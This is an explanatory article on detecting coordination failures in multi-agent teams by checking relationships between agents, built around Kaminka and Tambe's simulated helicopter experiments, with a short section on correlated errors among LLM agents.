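# Checking the relationships between agents to find failures in teams of robots and AI agents

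## What a relationship check is and why checks on single agents can miss failures

A multi-agent team is a group of robots or computer programs ("agents") that choose their own actions while working on a common task. Examples include simulated helicopters flying a mission, soccer robots, and programs built on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind AI chatbots) that divide the work on a piece of software. During a run, sensors break, messages go missing, and the surroundings change in ways nobody planned for. Execution monitoring means watching the agents while they work to notice failures in time to respond. Most monitors check each agent against its own task, but a monitor can also check whether the agents still have the right relationships to one another.

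Suppose three cars are driving in convoy on a motorway with a limit of 110 km/h. The drivers have agreed to stay within 200 metres of the car in front, and they set off 50 metres apart. The first two drive at 100 km/h and the third at 85 km/h. A monitor in each car checks that its speed is between 60 and 110 km/h and that it is on a mapped road. None of the monitors raises an alarm, but the third car falls about 4.2 metres further behind every second. The gap passes 200 metres after 36 seconds and is more than two and a half kilometres after ten minutes. If the first two cars then turn off at a junction and the third driver, too far back to see them, goes straight on, the convoy has split up even though every car is still on a mapped road at a legal speed. A monitor that compared the positions of the second and third cars would have raised an alarm within the first minute.

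In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, Kaminka and Tambe (2000) use the term "socially attentive monitoring" for watching relationships between agents, as opposed to progress towards goals. They point out that whether the cars in a convoy share a heading is a separate question from whether that heading leads to the destination. Three cars that stay together on the wrong motorway keep their relationship but fail their task, so a team also needs tests of progress.

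### Relationships as conditions on joint states

Kaminka and Tambe define a relationship as a relation on attributes of several agents' states, including their positions, actions, plans, goals and beliefs. If Sᵢ is the set of states that agent i can be in, a joint state is a list (s₁, …, sₙ) with one state for each agent, and a relationship R is the set of joint states that the team's rules allow. A per-agent check reads only one sᵢ, while a relationship check reads the states of two or more agents and raises an alarm when their combination falls outside R.

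Five kinds of relationship cover most of the cases that follow:

| Relationship | Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Same plan | All members carry out the same team plan | One member continues the old plan after the rest have switched |
| Formation | Distances and relative speeds stay within set limits | The third car drops back |
| Mutual exclusion | Two agents never do a given thing, or hold a given resource, at once | Two robots enter a narrow doorway together |
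| Role | Agents with the same role act alike, and someone fills each role the plan needs | One of two search robots stands still while its partner searches |
| Order of hand-offs | An agent starts only when its predecessor has finished, and uses the latest result | A program builds on a draft that its author has since replaced |

A check that reads another agent's state is a relationship check, even if it runs entirely inside one agent and is called "per-agent". For example, if the third car carries a radar and its own computer tests the distance to the car ahead, the test still depends on the positions of both cars.

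### Why separate checks cannot enforce some joint rules

Detection is sound if every alarm corresponds to a real failure, and complete if every real failure of the monitored kind raises an alarm. Either property is easy to get alone, since a monitor that never raises an alarm is sound and one that always does is complete. In *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, Kaminka and Tambe count errors by whether the relationship was actually violated, so a monitor that rightly reports that two agents' plans differ has made a correct detection even if it guesses wrongly which new plan one of them has adopted.

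For many relationships, even good per-agent checks cannot replace a relationship check. Suppose the check on agent i accepts the states in a set Aᵢ. No check raises an alarm exactly when every agent is in a state that its own check accepts, which means the joint state lies in A₁ × … × Aₙ. This is a product set, meaning that it contains every combination of the accepted individual states. Complete detection requires the product set to lie inside R, the set of allowed joint states, and sound detection requires R to lie inside the product set. Detection can therefore be both complete and sound only if the two sets are equal. If R is not a product set, any collection of per-agent checks will either miss a violation or reject a state that the rules allow.

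Checks on single agents can miss failures even in a team of two. Kaminka and Tambe describe simulated attack helicopters that hide behind a hill, pop up, shoot and hide again. In some missions, no two may shoot at the same time. If we ignore the moment of popping up and write H for hiding and S for shooting, the rule allows two helicopters to be in (H, H), (H, S) or (S, H), but not (S, S). Each helicopter hides in some allowed joint states and shoots in others, so its check must accept both H and S to avoid false alarms. But two such checks also accept (S, S). The designer could make the second helicopter's check reject S, which would catch (S, S) but also raise a false alarm at (H, S), where the second helicopter is allowed to shoot. Any pair of separate checks that excludes (S, S) will raise false alarms, because at least one of them must always reject shooting.

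A designer can test whether R is a product set by taking two allowed joint states and building a third, choosing each agent's part from one or the other. If any such mixture is forbidden, R is not a product set. For example, (H, S) and (S, H) can mix to give (S, S), which is forbidden. The same-plan relationship also fails the test. Three agents choosing among four plans have 64 possible combinations, and only four put everyone on the same plan. Per-agent checks that accept each of the four plans will also accept the other 60 combinations. Speed limits pass the test because any legal speed for one agent is compatible with any legal speed for another, so per-agent checks are enough.

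One way engineers work around this limitation is to settle for a smaller product set inside R and accept the lost freedom. Jennings, in *Commitments and conventions*, gives the example of a team building a house on a budget of £250,000, and observes that agents who each optimise their own part are unlikely to keep to it. With two contractors, capping each at £125,000 would guarantee that they stay within budget, but it would also reject an acceptable job in which one spends £150,000 and the other £80,000. Letting one helicopter shoot only in even minutes and the other only in odd minutes gives up freedom in the same way, which may be worthwhile where demand is predictable.

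The argument assumes that all combinations can occur, so a second way to avoid its conclusion is to make the forbidden combination impossible. If there is a single token, and no helicopter can shoot without holding it, then (S, S) never occurs and it is enough to check that each helicopter shoots only while holding the token. The relationship must still hold, but the token now enforces it. Suppose the token is a message, and a retransmission creates a second copy. Both helicopters then hold a token, pass their per-agent checks, and shoot.

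Giving each check more data about its own agent does not change the result, because the state sᵢ can already include a full log of everything agent i has done and sensed. If that log contains reports of what the other agents are doing, a check that uses them is indirectly reading those agents' states, and the reports may be out of date.

Program verification has the same problem. A program often consists of several threads, which run side by side and share memory. Slides by Rybalchenko and co-workers describe a method that stores the states of each thread separately, so the computation needed grows only polynomially with the number of threads. The method sometimes fails, and the slides give a mutual exclusion protocol as an example. Storing the threads separately replaces the set of joint states with a product set, which loses the information about which thread excludes which.

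### Failures missed in principle and failures missed in practice

Some failures get past per-agent checks for other reasons. In one of Kaminka and Tambe's cases, a helicopter flew past its landing point because its sensor did not detect the place. The helicopter's own condition monitors raised no alarm. *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK* explains that "individual agents are behaving correctly given their task-specific input". That is true of the software, but a self-test of the sensor might have found the fault without checking any other helicopter.

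If each agent's part of the bad joint state also occurs in some allowed joint state, no per-agent check can catch the violation without also raising false alarms in allowed states, so the failure is missed in principle. If some agent's part occurs in no allowed joint state, such as a dead sensor when every allowed state requires a working one, a check on that agent alone could have caught the violation, and the failure is missed only in practice. A message lost between two working radios usually belongs to the first group, because the sender's state is normal after sending a message and the receiver's state is normal when none has arrived.

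Khalastchi and Kalech (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems*, describe a faulty plan for a team of foraging robots that leaves one robot idle and sends two others to the same area, where they get in each other's way. Every robot is healthy, and standing idle or searching that area is sometimes right, so the fault lies only in the combination of their actions. The paper also lists faults inside single robots that surface as coordination faults, including bad local perception, an overloaded processor and broken actuators. A relationship check is one of several remedies for these faults.

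A relationship check that catches a double booking of one resource may have done something that no set of separate checks could do at the same false-alarm rate. A dead sensor could perhaps have been caught by a simpler test. The relationship check is still useful there, because a self-test only covers faults that somebody thought of in advance, while one comparison between teammates can expose faults with many different causes. Kaminka and Tambe hypothesize that judging whether two agents keep a relationship is often much easier than judging whether each acts correctly towards its goal. The convoy example makes this plausible, since anyone can see that two cars are driving in different directions without knowing where either should go. How far the hypothesis holds elsewhere depends on how visible the relevant states are.

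### The parts of a monitor

Kaminka and Tambe's monitor has four parts. The first stores the relationships that should hold between agents and lists the agents involved in each. These relationships determine what the rest of the monitor has to track. For example, checking a formation requires the agents' positions and speeds, while checking that agents are following the same plan requires their plans.

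The second part builds a model of what the agents are actually doing. Agents can report their own states by message, but that requires a channel that is fast, reliable and safe to use. The alternative is plan recognition, which infers an agent's plan from its visible behaviour. It works when radios fail, but the results can be ambiguous because different plans can produce similar behaviour.

A third part compares the model with the stored relationships, using a test that depends on the relationship. Under a same-plan rule, a difference between two agents signals a failure, while under mutual exclusion, the failure is two agents doing the same thing. For formations, the monitor tests whether each helicopter's velocity relative to the leader stays within a nominal range.

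The last step, diagnosis, confirms the violation and looks for a difference in the agents' beliefs that would explain it. Suppose the third driver in the convoy has kept up and sees both cars ahead turn left, though she has seen no reason to turn. By comparing headings, she can detect that they differ, but not which car is in error. The diagnosis is that the others probably saw a road sign she missed, so she can turn too or look for the sign.

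### Where the first relationships came from

Someone has to specify the relationships that this kind of monitor checks. The earliest general ones came from theories of teamwork, which were meant to explain what it takes for a group to act together. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) begins with the example of driving. Drivers who agree to travel as a convoy are a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they act at the same time and coordinate through signs and rules.

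*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows how a convoy can break up although both drivers have the right intention. One driver leads, and the other follows until he knows his way home. Each intends to do his part and knows that the other does too. Then the leader realises that he has no idea where the follower lives. His goal is now impossible, so he drops it and speeds away, which nothing in the agreement forbids. Even a considerate leader may drive on if the follower stops with engine problems, because he may conclude that the follower has recognised the road.

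Their remedy, which later writers call Joint Intentions theory, is a joint commitment. Until all members mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, each member must either still pursue it or, having privately concluded that it is finished, be committed to making this known to the rest. This is a relationship in the sense defined above, and it is not a product set, because whether one member may drive off alone depends on whether everyone knows that the convoy is over.

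*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) presents a second theory, SharedPlans. Members of a group with a collaborative plan must mutually believe in a recipe for the task, even if only a partial one. They must intend that the whole task gets done and that their partners succeed in their parts, and there must be individual or group plans for the subtasks. Members need not know much about each other's work. In the paper's running example, Kate and Dan make dinner together. Kate need not know how Dan makes lasagna, but they cannot both use one pan at the same time. Grosz and Kraus argue from beliefs and intentions that collaborative plans cannot be reduced to the plans of individuals. The pan example leads to the same conclusion, because the product set of the cooks' individually acceptable plans can include pairs in which both use the pan at once.

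Jennings separates commitments from conventions, which the theory of joint commitment combines. Commitments are pledges to act, and conventions are the rules for reconsidering a pledge and for telling others. One of his sample conventions is for teams with little communication capacity. An agent that fulfils a commitment informs everyone whose work is related to it. An agent that abandons one must inform those who strongly depend on it, and informs the weakly dependent only if the channel has room. A monitor can use such a convention directly as a hand-off rule, because it specifies which agents should have been told what after each event.

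All of this depends on mutual belief, in which each member believes a fact, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. Jennings cites a proof that agents cannot attain mutual belief when messages may fail to arrive, so a working system needs a simpler substitute. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* provides one in STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules that gives software agents a model of teamwork. When a step involves the entire team, STEAM requires the entire team to agree on it, and an agent that finds a reason to end the step must normally tell the others first. The designer can also specify how the team's task depends on its members' roles. In an AND-combination, the task succeeds only if every role does, while in an OR-combination one success is enough. A role dependency means that one agent can do its part only if another does.

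Tambe wrote STEAM to make agents cooperate, and Kaminka and Tambe used the same model to monitor the agents. They drew from it the condition that all team members must be carrying out the same team plan at any given moment. A monitor can test this by comparing the members' plans, without establishing what each member believes about the others.

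## Helicopter pilots who stopped following the same plan

Kaminka and Tambe built their monitor because their simulated helicopter pilots kept failing mid-mission. The pilots flew in ModSAF, a battlefield simulator for military training. According to AIAI's *ModSAF (Modular Semi-Automated Forces)*, one operator can control large numbers of simulated aircraft, vehicles and soldiers, which are realistic enough that users do not notice that computers are steering them. Each helicopter had its own pilot program, with its own sensor data and a radio link to the others.

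In the mission that became their main test case, two attackers and a scout fly in formation to a way-point, a position fixed in advance. The attackers land there, and the scout flies ahead to look for the enemy. After finding the enemy, the scout sends the attackers a message to join it.

In one run, a sensor fault kept one attacker from detecting the way-point. The other attacker landed correctly, while the faulty one flew on with the scout towards the enemy. In another run, all three helicopters detected the way-point and the scout found the enemy, but one attacker never received the message. That attacker stayed behind indefinitely while the other two continued the mission.

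Such breakdowns were common. Tambe lists a sample from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of its company waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot processed its orders before the others and flew towards the battle alone. Tambe first tried writing a special coordination plan for each failure, but new failures kept appearing as the missions grew more complex. STEAM's general teamwork rules prevented many of them, but Kaminka and Tambe found that the rules were not enough.

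### Why no pilot noticed

The designers had given every pilot condition monitors, which test for events such as reaching the way-point or receiving the scout's message. The monitors did not trigger because each attacker acted correctly on its own input, and the way-point or the message never appeared in that input.

Kaminka and Tambe (1997) point out in *Towards Social Comparison for Failure Detection* that model-based diagnosis, a more elaborate self-check, has the same weakness. It feeds the agent's sensor data into a model of the agent and compares the model's output with what the agent does. If the way-point is missing from the data, both the model and the agent produce "fly on", and the comparison finds no discrepancy.

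The teammates did not help either, because each pilot assumed the others were coordinating with it when it received no message to the contrary. STEAM normally makes an agent announce the end of a joint step, but pilots keep radio traffic low to save effort and avoid exposing themselves to the enemy. Kaminka and Tambe (1998), in *What is Wrong With Us?*, note that a pilot may not mention a landmark within its teammates' visual range because it assumes they can all see it. The faulty attacker had seen its teammate land, but its program did not use that observation, although human observers quickly saw that something was wrong.

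Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of failure reports from ModSAF and from RoboCup, a simulated soccer competition. The agents involved did not detect their own error in any of these cases. Kaminka and Tambe's preliminary estimate is that "upwards of 30%" of the reported failures involved a violated relationship. They do not state how many reports they counted or how they classified them, so the figure is only a rough guide. It also includes failures that the agents could have detected in principle but missed in practice, such as the one caused by the way-point sensor.

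The helicopters could not report continuously by radio because they operated in hostile territory, the reports would have added too much radio traffic, and in some of the failures the radio had broken. The monitor therefore relied on plan recognition.

### Inferring plans from behaviour

Each pilot chooses its actions from a tree of plans. The root is "execute-mission", the next levels are team plans, which all members should carry out together, and the lowest levels are individual plans, such as a particular way of flying. Every plan has selection conditions, which allow it to start, and termination conditions, which end it. For example, the plan for flying to the way-point ends when the pilot sees the enemy, detects the way-point or receives an order to halt. At any moment, a pilot is executing one path from the root to a leaf.

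Four team plans matter in the experiments, and some of them look alike from outside:

| Team plan | What the scout does | What the attackers do |
|---|---|---|
| F: fly the planned route | Flies | Fly |
| W: wait at the way-point | Flies ahead | Land |
| H: halt on orders from headquarters | Lands | Land |
| J: join the scout | Lands and waits | Fly to the scout |

Kaminka and Tambe wrote a plan-recognition program called RESL (REal-time Situated Least-commitments). For each helicopter it watches, RESL starts with the complete tree of plans and compares the helicopter's speed, altitude and other behaviour with what each plan would produce. It flags the plans that match and passes the flags up to those plans' parents. If none of a plan's children match, RESL marks the plan as not matching. The flags that remain show every path that could explain the behaviour.

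Suppose all three helicopters have detected the way-point and switched to W. An outside observer sees the scout flying ahead, which fits F or W, and two attackers on the ground, which fits W or H. A team hypothesis combines one candidate plan for each helicopter, written here in the order scout, first attacker, second attacker. Two candidates for each helicopter give eight hypotheses. Kaminka and Tambe mention eight but list only seven, leaving out (F,H,W). If the first attacker is the observer, it knows its own plan is W, which leaves four.

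The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten helicopters with two candidate plans each would give 1,024 team hypotheses. RESL stores only the candidate plans for each helicopter, 20 in this example, and leaves the combinations implicit.

### Comparing the plans

The monitor compares the helicopters' plans level by level, starting at the top of the tree. All three helicopters are executing the mission, so the monitor moves down a level and compares the team plans there. If two helicopters have different team plans, it reports a failure. If the plans agree, it moves down another level. It stops at individual plans, where differences are normal. For example, an attacker sitting on the ground and a scout flying ahead are both doing their part in W. The method assumes a "simple team", one without sub-teams that carry out different team plans.

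With several team hypotheses, the comparison gives conflicting results. Under (W,W,W) everything is fine, while under (F,W,H) every helicopter is following a different plan. Kaminka and Tambe rank the hypotheses by coherence:

coherence = number of agents modelled ÷ number of distinct plans in the hypothesis

The hypothesis (W,W,W) contains one plan for three agents, so its coherence is 3. (W,W,H) has two plans and a coherence of 3/2, and (F,W,H) has three plans and a coherence of 1. The monitor selects the hypothesis with the highest coherence, because pilots who are trying to work together should agree more often than they disagree. It breaks ties at random. Engineers use a similar rule when they prefer the diagnosis that assumes the fewest faults.

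A system that chooses the most coherent hypothesis raises an alarm only if no single plan could explain the behaviour of every helicopter. One that chooses the least coherent hypothesis raises an alarm whenever the observations allow for the possibility that the helicopters are following different plans.

### What one watcher catches

Kaminka and Tambe tested the method on every variation of the two original failures, with one team member watching the others. The lost-message failure has five variations: everyone receives the message, only the first attacker misses it, only the second misses it, both miss it, or the scout never identifies the enemy and so sends nothing. The plans differ in three of the five. When the scout was the watcher and the monitor selected the most coherent hypothesis, it detected all three and raised no false alarms. It also detected all three when an attacker was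 the watcher.

One of these detections relied on a wrong guess about the attackers' plan. When both attackers missed the message, they stayed on the ground under plan W. They would have looked the same under a halt order (H), and the random tie-break selected H for both. The alarm was still correct, because the scout was executing J, which differs from both W and H.

The way-point failure was harder. Each of the three helicopters either detects the way-point and switches to W or misses it and stays with F, which gives eight cases. The plans differ in six of them. The table below gives the results when one attacker watches the team.

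| Case | Who missed the way-point | Actual plans (scout, watcher, other attacker) | Most coherent hypothesis | Least coherent hypothesis | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | (W,W,W) | No alarm, correct | False alarm | Verify |
| 2 | Watcher | (W,F,W) | Detected | Detected | Failure |
| 3 | Other attacker | (W,W,F) | Detected | Detected | Failure |
| 4 | Both attackers | (W,F,F) | Missed | Detected | Verify |
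| 5 | Scout | (F,W,W) | Missed | Detected | Verify |
| 6 | Scout and watcher | (F,F,W) | Detected | Detected | Failure |
| 7 | Scout and other attacker | (F,W,F) | Detected | Detected | Failure |
| 8 | All three | (F,F,F) | No alarm, correct | False alarm | Verify |

Choosing the most coherent hypothesis missed two of the six failures and gave no false alarms. Both misses happened because the scout flies forward whether or not it has detected the way-point. In case 4, the two attackers are still flying the route, and the scout's flight fits that plan, so the watcher concludes that all three agree. In case 5, both attackers have landed under W, and the scout's flight also fits W. Choosing the least coherent hypothesis caught all six failures but gave false alarms in the two cases where the plans agreed.

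Cases 1 and 5 differ only in the scout's plan, as do 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8, so the watching attacker can't tell the two cases in each pair apart. This does no harm in cases 2, 3, 6 and 7, because the two attackers visibly disagree and the team has split whichever plan the scout follows. The other two pairs each contain one real failure and one team in agreement.

### Why coherence alone cannot settle it

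Three theorems show that these results apply beyond helicopters. All three assume that the team is simple and that the watcher's modelling is complete, meaning that the candidate plans always include the one a teammate is actually executing.

Detection with the most coherent hypothesis is sound, meaning that every alarm corresponds to a real failure (Theorem 1). Suppose that no failure has occurred and all n agents are executing the same plan P. Because the modelling is complete, P is among the candidates for every agent, so (P, …, P) is one of the team hypotheses, and its coherence is n, the highest possible value. The watcher may select a different hypothesis that ties with it, but any hypothesis with coherence n also assigns the same plan to every agent, so the watcher raises no alarm.

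Theorem 2 states that detection with the least coherent hypothesis is complete. If a failure has occurred, the true hypothesis contains at least two different plans. The least coherent hypothesis contains at least as many, so it too produces an alarm. (The appendix of the 2000 paper misprints the theorem as a repeat of Theorem 1, but the proof below it is the right one.)

Both proofs depend on the assumption of complete modelling. Suppose all three helicopters are executing W, but the watcher's sensors wrongly show its landed teammate as airborne. The candidate plans for that teammate are then F and J, which leaves out the true plan, W. No plan fits all three helicopters, so even the most coherent hypothesis gives a false alarm. A pilot that does something outside the library of known plans can cause the same problem.

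By Theorem 3, no deterministic rule that uses coherence alone can be both sound and complete, even one between the two extremes. Suppose the watcher is executing P₁, and its teammate behaves identically under P₁ and P₂. The watcher has the same two hypotheses, (P₁,P₁) and (P₁,P₂), whichever plan the teammate is executing, so a deterministic rule must select the same one each time. If it selects (P₁,P₁), it misses the failure when the teammate is executing P₂, and if it selects (P₁,P₂), it raises a false alarm when the teammate is executing P₁.

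The argument holds however the rule ranks the hypotheses, so the 1999 version by Kaminka and Tambe covers every rule that uses no outside knowledge. Tossing a coin would not help either. The odds would be the same in both situations, so a rule that sometimes catches the failure would also sometimes raise the false alarm. The watcher needs more information, such as a message from the scout or a report from a teammate with a better view.

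### Keeping two hypotheses

A single watcher can at least tell when it needs that information. Kaminka and Tambe have it keep both the most coherent and the least coherent hypothesis and run the comparison on each. If even the most coherent hypothesis contains a disagreement, a failure has certainly occurred (Theorem 1). If even the least coherent one contains no disagreement, the team is certainly in agreement (Theorem 2). When the two results differ, the program returns "possible failure", and the watcher has to verify it, for instance by asking a teammate over the radio.

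In the way-point experiment, a watcher using only the least coherent hypothesis would raise an alarm in all eight cases and have to verify them all. With both hypotheses, it needs to verify only cases 1, 4, 5 and 8, because in the others both hypotheses imply a failure and no message is necessary. The method also takes little computation. The watching attacker has 24 team hypotheses across the eight cases, with up to four at a time, but it never has to examine more than two at a time.

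The saving of one half counts each case once, but the cases are not equally likely. Case 1, in which nothing has gone wrong, should be by far the most common if the sensors usually work. The watching attacker has to verify in that case, because it can never rule out from the scout's flight that the scout missed the way-point. If 95 missions out of 100 go normally, the two-hypothesis method still requires verification in at least those 95, so it saves messages mainly in missions that have already gone wrong. A watcher with a less ambiguous view would do better, so choosing the right watcher matters as much as choosing the right rule.

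### Finding the belief behind a disagreement

Kaminka and Tambe's method looks for the cause of a split by inferring each pilot's beliefs from its plan. A pilot still executing a plan presumably believes that none of the plan's termination conditions hold. One that has just started a plan presumably believes that the plan's selection conditions hold. The second inference is reliable only if the watcher recognises the new plan as soon as it starts, since those conditions may change later.

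Consider the original failure, with the faulty attacker as the watcher. It is still executing F, so its relevant beliefs are

B₁ = {way-point not detected, no enemy seen, no halt order}.

Its teammate has landed and appears to have switched to W, which gives

B₂ = {way-point detected, no message from the scout}.

The teamwork model requires members to agree on these matters, so the union of the two sets should contain no contradiction. The diagnosis is the one contradiction it does contain, which concerns the way-point. The faulty attacker can now adopt its teammate's belief. This ends F and makes W available, so the helicopter lands even though its own sensor never detected the way-point.

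The longer the lists of conditions, the more combinations of beliefs could explain a switch. If the old plan has T alternative termination conditions and the new one has P alternative selection conditions, there are up to 2ᵀ × 2ᴾ candidates. For the switch from F to W, the limit is 16, because F has three termination conditions and W has one selection condition. The program discards self-contradictory candidates and gives priority to those with the fewest beliefs.

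The same reasoning can reveal events that the watcher cannot sense. In one scenario, the enemy shot down the scout, and only some of the pilots knew. Those pilots began exchanging messages to reassign the scout's role, but the others ignored the messages because they did not see the reason for them. Kaminka and Tambe describe how a pilot with the monitor inferred from these messages that its teammates were replanning. Replanning begins only when the current plan has become unachievable, and the only possible reason was that the scout could not complete its mission.

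Diagnosis needs better information than detection. After the lost message, the scout correctly detected that both attackers had failed to join it, but it had guessed H instead of W. Working back from H suggests that headquarters has ordered a halt, when the attackers have only not heard from the scout. A scout acting on this diagnosis might query headquarters instead of resending its message. In Kaminka and Tambe's experiments, diagnosis failed whenever the selected hypothesis was wrong.

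A wrong guess can also make the faulty agent look like part of the majority. In case 2 of the way-point experiment, only the watcher has missed the way-point, but the watcher's selected hypothesis puts the scout on F as well, so two helicopters appear to be flying the route while one has landed for no reason. Kaminka and Tambe had suggested following the majority as a simple way to decide who is right, while warning of its limits. Here, that rule would favor the agent with the broken sensor. In case 4, both attackers have missed the way-point, so the majority really is wrong. Identifying the faulty agent is even harder in larger teams.

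Copying a teammate works no better. If the watching attacker imitated the other attacker, it would act correctly in cases 2 and 6, but in cases 3 and 7 it would abandon a correct landing to follow a teammate with a broken sensor. The scout has no other scout to imitate.

The 1998 experiments tested detection, diagnosis and recovery together. Kaminka and Tambe put the monitor on only one helicopter at a time, an attacker in seven cases of way-point failure and the scout in seven. Out of the 14 cases, the monitor detected 11 and diagnosed nine, and the helicopters recovered in all nine. In the two cases that were detected but not diagnosed, the scout itself had missed the way-point and saw one attacker land and the other fly on, so it could not tell which plan the rest of the team was following.

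Kaminka and Tambe state that monitors with a single-agent perspective would have detected none of the 14 failures, even if every helicopter had one. This follows from the experiment's setup, because every failure was a missing percept and each helicopter's own checks relied on its percepts being complete. The result is strong evidence about this kind of fault, but all 14 cases are variations of a single breakdown.

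The 1998 attacker also detected case 5 in the table, in which only the scout missed the way-point. This was one of the two failures missed in the later study. The earlier monitor used a different plan-recognition program, RESCteam, which may explain the difference. If so, detection rates depend on how the program resolves ambiguous behaviour as well as on the rule for comparing plans.

Recovery in these experiments also relied on the assumption that sensors may miss a landmark but never report one that is not there. If a teammate lands because of a false reading, a pilot that adopts its belief will land in the wrong place too. The two plans then agree again, so comparing them no longer reveals the error.

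### When the whole team is wrong together

Three of the 14 failures went undetected in 1998. One was the ambiguous case in which both attackers had missed the way-point and one of them was the watcher. In the other two, all three helicopters had missed it and flew on in formation, all executing F, so no relationship was broken. By the later study's definition, these two are not relationship failures, which means 11 of the 12 relationship failures were detected.

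Assuming the worst about the team does not solve this problem. The least coherent hypothesis triggers an alarm in case 8, but only because the scout might be executing W. If the watcher asks, the scout reports that it is executing F, and the watcher dismisses the alarm. All three then continue past the way-point.

The lost-message experiment has a similar case. If the scout never identifies the enemy, it sends no message. The attackers wait, the scout searches indefinitely, and all three agree on W. Kaminka and Tambe note that this is not a relationship failure. A time limit on the search could catch it.

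These cases also occurred outside the planned experiments. In one case on Tambe's list, every helicopter in a company ran out of ammunition, and the company failed to infer that its mission could not continue. In another, the orders assigned nobody to scout, so the whole company waited at the holding point indefinitely. A same-plan check would not have detected either failure. A check on roles could have found the missing scout, because it violates a different relationship, that somebody must fill each role. But comparing the helicopters with one another would not have revealed that they all needed ammunition.

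A reviewer of the 1998 paper asked what would happen if the pilots had no condition monitors at all. Kaminka and Tambe answered that none could detect the way-point, so all would fly on together and the comparison would find nothing. At least one pilot's condition monitors have to work before its teammates can learn anything from its behaviour.

How much this matters depends on whether the agents' errors have a common cause. If three sensors each independently miss the way-point 5% of the time, all three will miss it together about once in 8,000 missions. If every pilot also uses the same mission orders, and those orders give the wrong coordinates once in 100 missions, shared failures become about 80 times as common. Adding a fourth helicopter would make simultaneous sensor failures rarer, but it would not prevent failures caused by the wrong coordinates.

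LLM agents are especially likely to share such causes of error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of many models, including 71 on a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer substantially more often than the one third of the time expected by chance, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement on errors was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models. A team of strong models from different companies may therefore offer less protection than its variety suggests.

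How often a whole group is wrong together varies widely with the task. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of models on 198 problems and found six where the panel's unanimous answer was marked wrong. Two of these were grading mistakes, leaving four real errors, or 2% of the problems. Each of the four came from a shared convention or rule of thumb. In one chemistry problem, for example, every model named the right compound but omitted the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

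Medical questions gave much higher rates. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed in the first round. On three standard benchmarks, between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the answers were unanimous 29% of the time, and 79% of those were wrong. These wrong answers covered about 23% of all the questions in the set, and a check for disagreement alone would have missed them all.

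A reviewer who does not share the group's starting point can sometimes break a false consensus. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes three LLM agents that read the same specification while looking for bugs in wolfSSL, an encryption library. All three made the same mistake about byte order, the order in which a computer stores the bytes of a number. A stronger agent that started without their context found the error. In a second project, the agents unanimously dismissed a bug because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file. An agent with a different task then found a way to trigger it with 4.8 KB. The paper presents these two cases only as illustrations.

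Telling a model to disagree seems to achieve little. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving the model retrieved documents that contradicted the consensus overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers on the three standard benchmarks, and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. The documents added information from outside the group, as a working way-point sensor would have done for the helicopters, but they left at least 73% of the wrong answers in place.

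## Who has to watch whom, and what messages reveal

The attacker that watched its team in the way-point experiment missed two failures because the scout flies forward under both plan F (fly the route) and plan W (wait at the way-point). The attackers' plan is easier to infer, since they fly under F and land under W. In case 4, where both attackers have missed the way-point, the scout is executing W and sees two teammates in the air that should be on the ground. In case 5, where only the scout has missed it, the scout is executing F and sees two teammates on the ground that should be flying. Kaminka and Tambe repeated all eight cases with the scout as the watcher. Using the most coherent hypothesis, the scout detected all six failures and raised no false alarms.

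The attackers can detect some failures that the scout misses. If headquarters orders a halt and only the scout fails to hear it, the attackers land under plan H (halt) while the scout flies on under W. The scout notices nothing because it expects the attackers to be on the ground under W, but both attackers can see that the scout is flying when it should have landed. A team in which everyone watches everyone would catch both kinds of failure, but it needs n(n − 1) watching links for n agents, which is six for three helicopters and 110 for a soccer team of eleven.

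### Key agents

Kaminka and Tambe reduce this cost by working out whose behaviour is informative. Write M(B/P) for the set of plans that fit agent B's visible behaviour while B is executing P. B is a key agent for two plans P₁ and P₂ if M(B/P₁) and M(B/P₂) have no plan in common, so that no observer can mistake one for the other. For the four helicopter plans, including J (join the scout), the key agents are:

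| Plans | Scout | Attackers | Key agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and W | Flies in both | Fly in F, land in W | Attackers |
| F and H | Flies in F, lands in H | Fly in F, land in H | All three |
| F and J | Flies in F, lands in J | Fly in both | Scout |
| W and H | Flies in W, lands in H | Land in both | Scout |
| W and J | Flies in W, lands in J | Land in W, fly in J | All three |
| H and J | Lands in both | Land in H, fly in J | Attackers |

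Kaminka and Tambe's table omits the scout for F and H, although in their text the scout flies in one and lands in the other. They call a set of plans observably partitioned if every pair of plans in it has at least one key agent, which is true here.

A key agent can help its teammates detect that its plan differs from theirs. Suppose A is executing P₁, B is executing P₂, and B is a key agent for the two plans. If A's modelling is complete, P₁ belongs to M(B/P₁). Because B is a key agent, P₁ cannot also belong to M(B/P₂), the set of plans A considers possible for B. A therefore finds no candidate that agrees with its own plan and raises an alarm. B may notice nothing, because A might behave the same way under both plans.

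Theorem 4 extends this to the whole team. It assumes a simple team with an observably partitioned set of plans, in which every member watches all the key agents, has complete modelling and uses the most coherent hypothesis. Detection is then sound and complete, and at least one member raises an alarm whenever the team has split.

Soundness follows from Theorem 1. For completeness, suppose that one member is executing P₁ and another P₂, and let K be a key agent for that pair. There are three cases:

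1. K is executing P₁. The member on P₂ sees that K's behaviour does not fit P₂ and raises an alarm.
2. K is executing P₂. The member on P₁ raises an alarm for the same reason.
3. K is executing some other plan Q. Kaminka and Tambe argue that K must behave visibly differently under Q than under P₁ or P₂, so a member on one of those plans will notice. Otherwise Q would belong to both M(K/P₁) and M(K/P₂), which have no plan in common.

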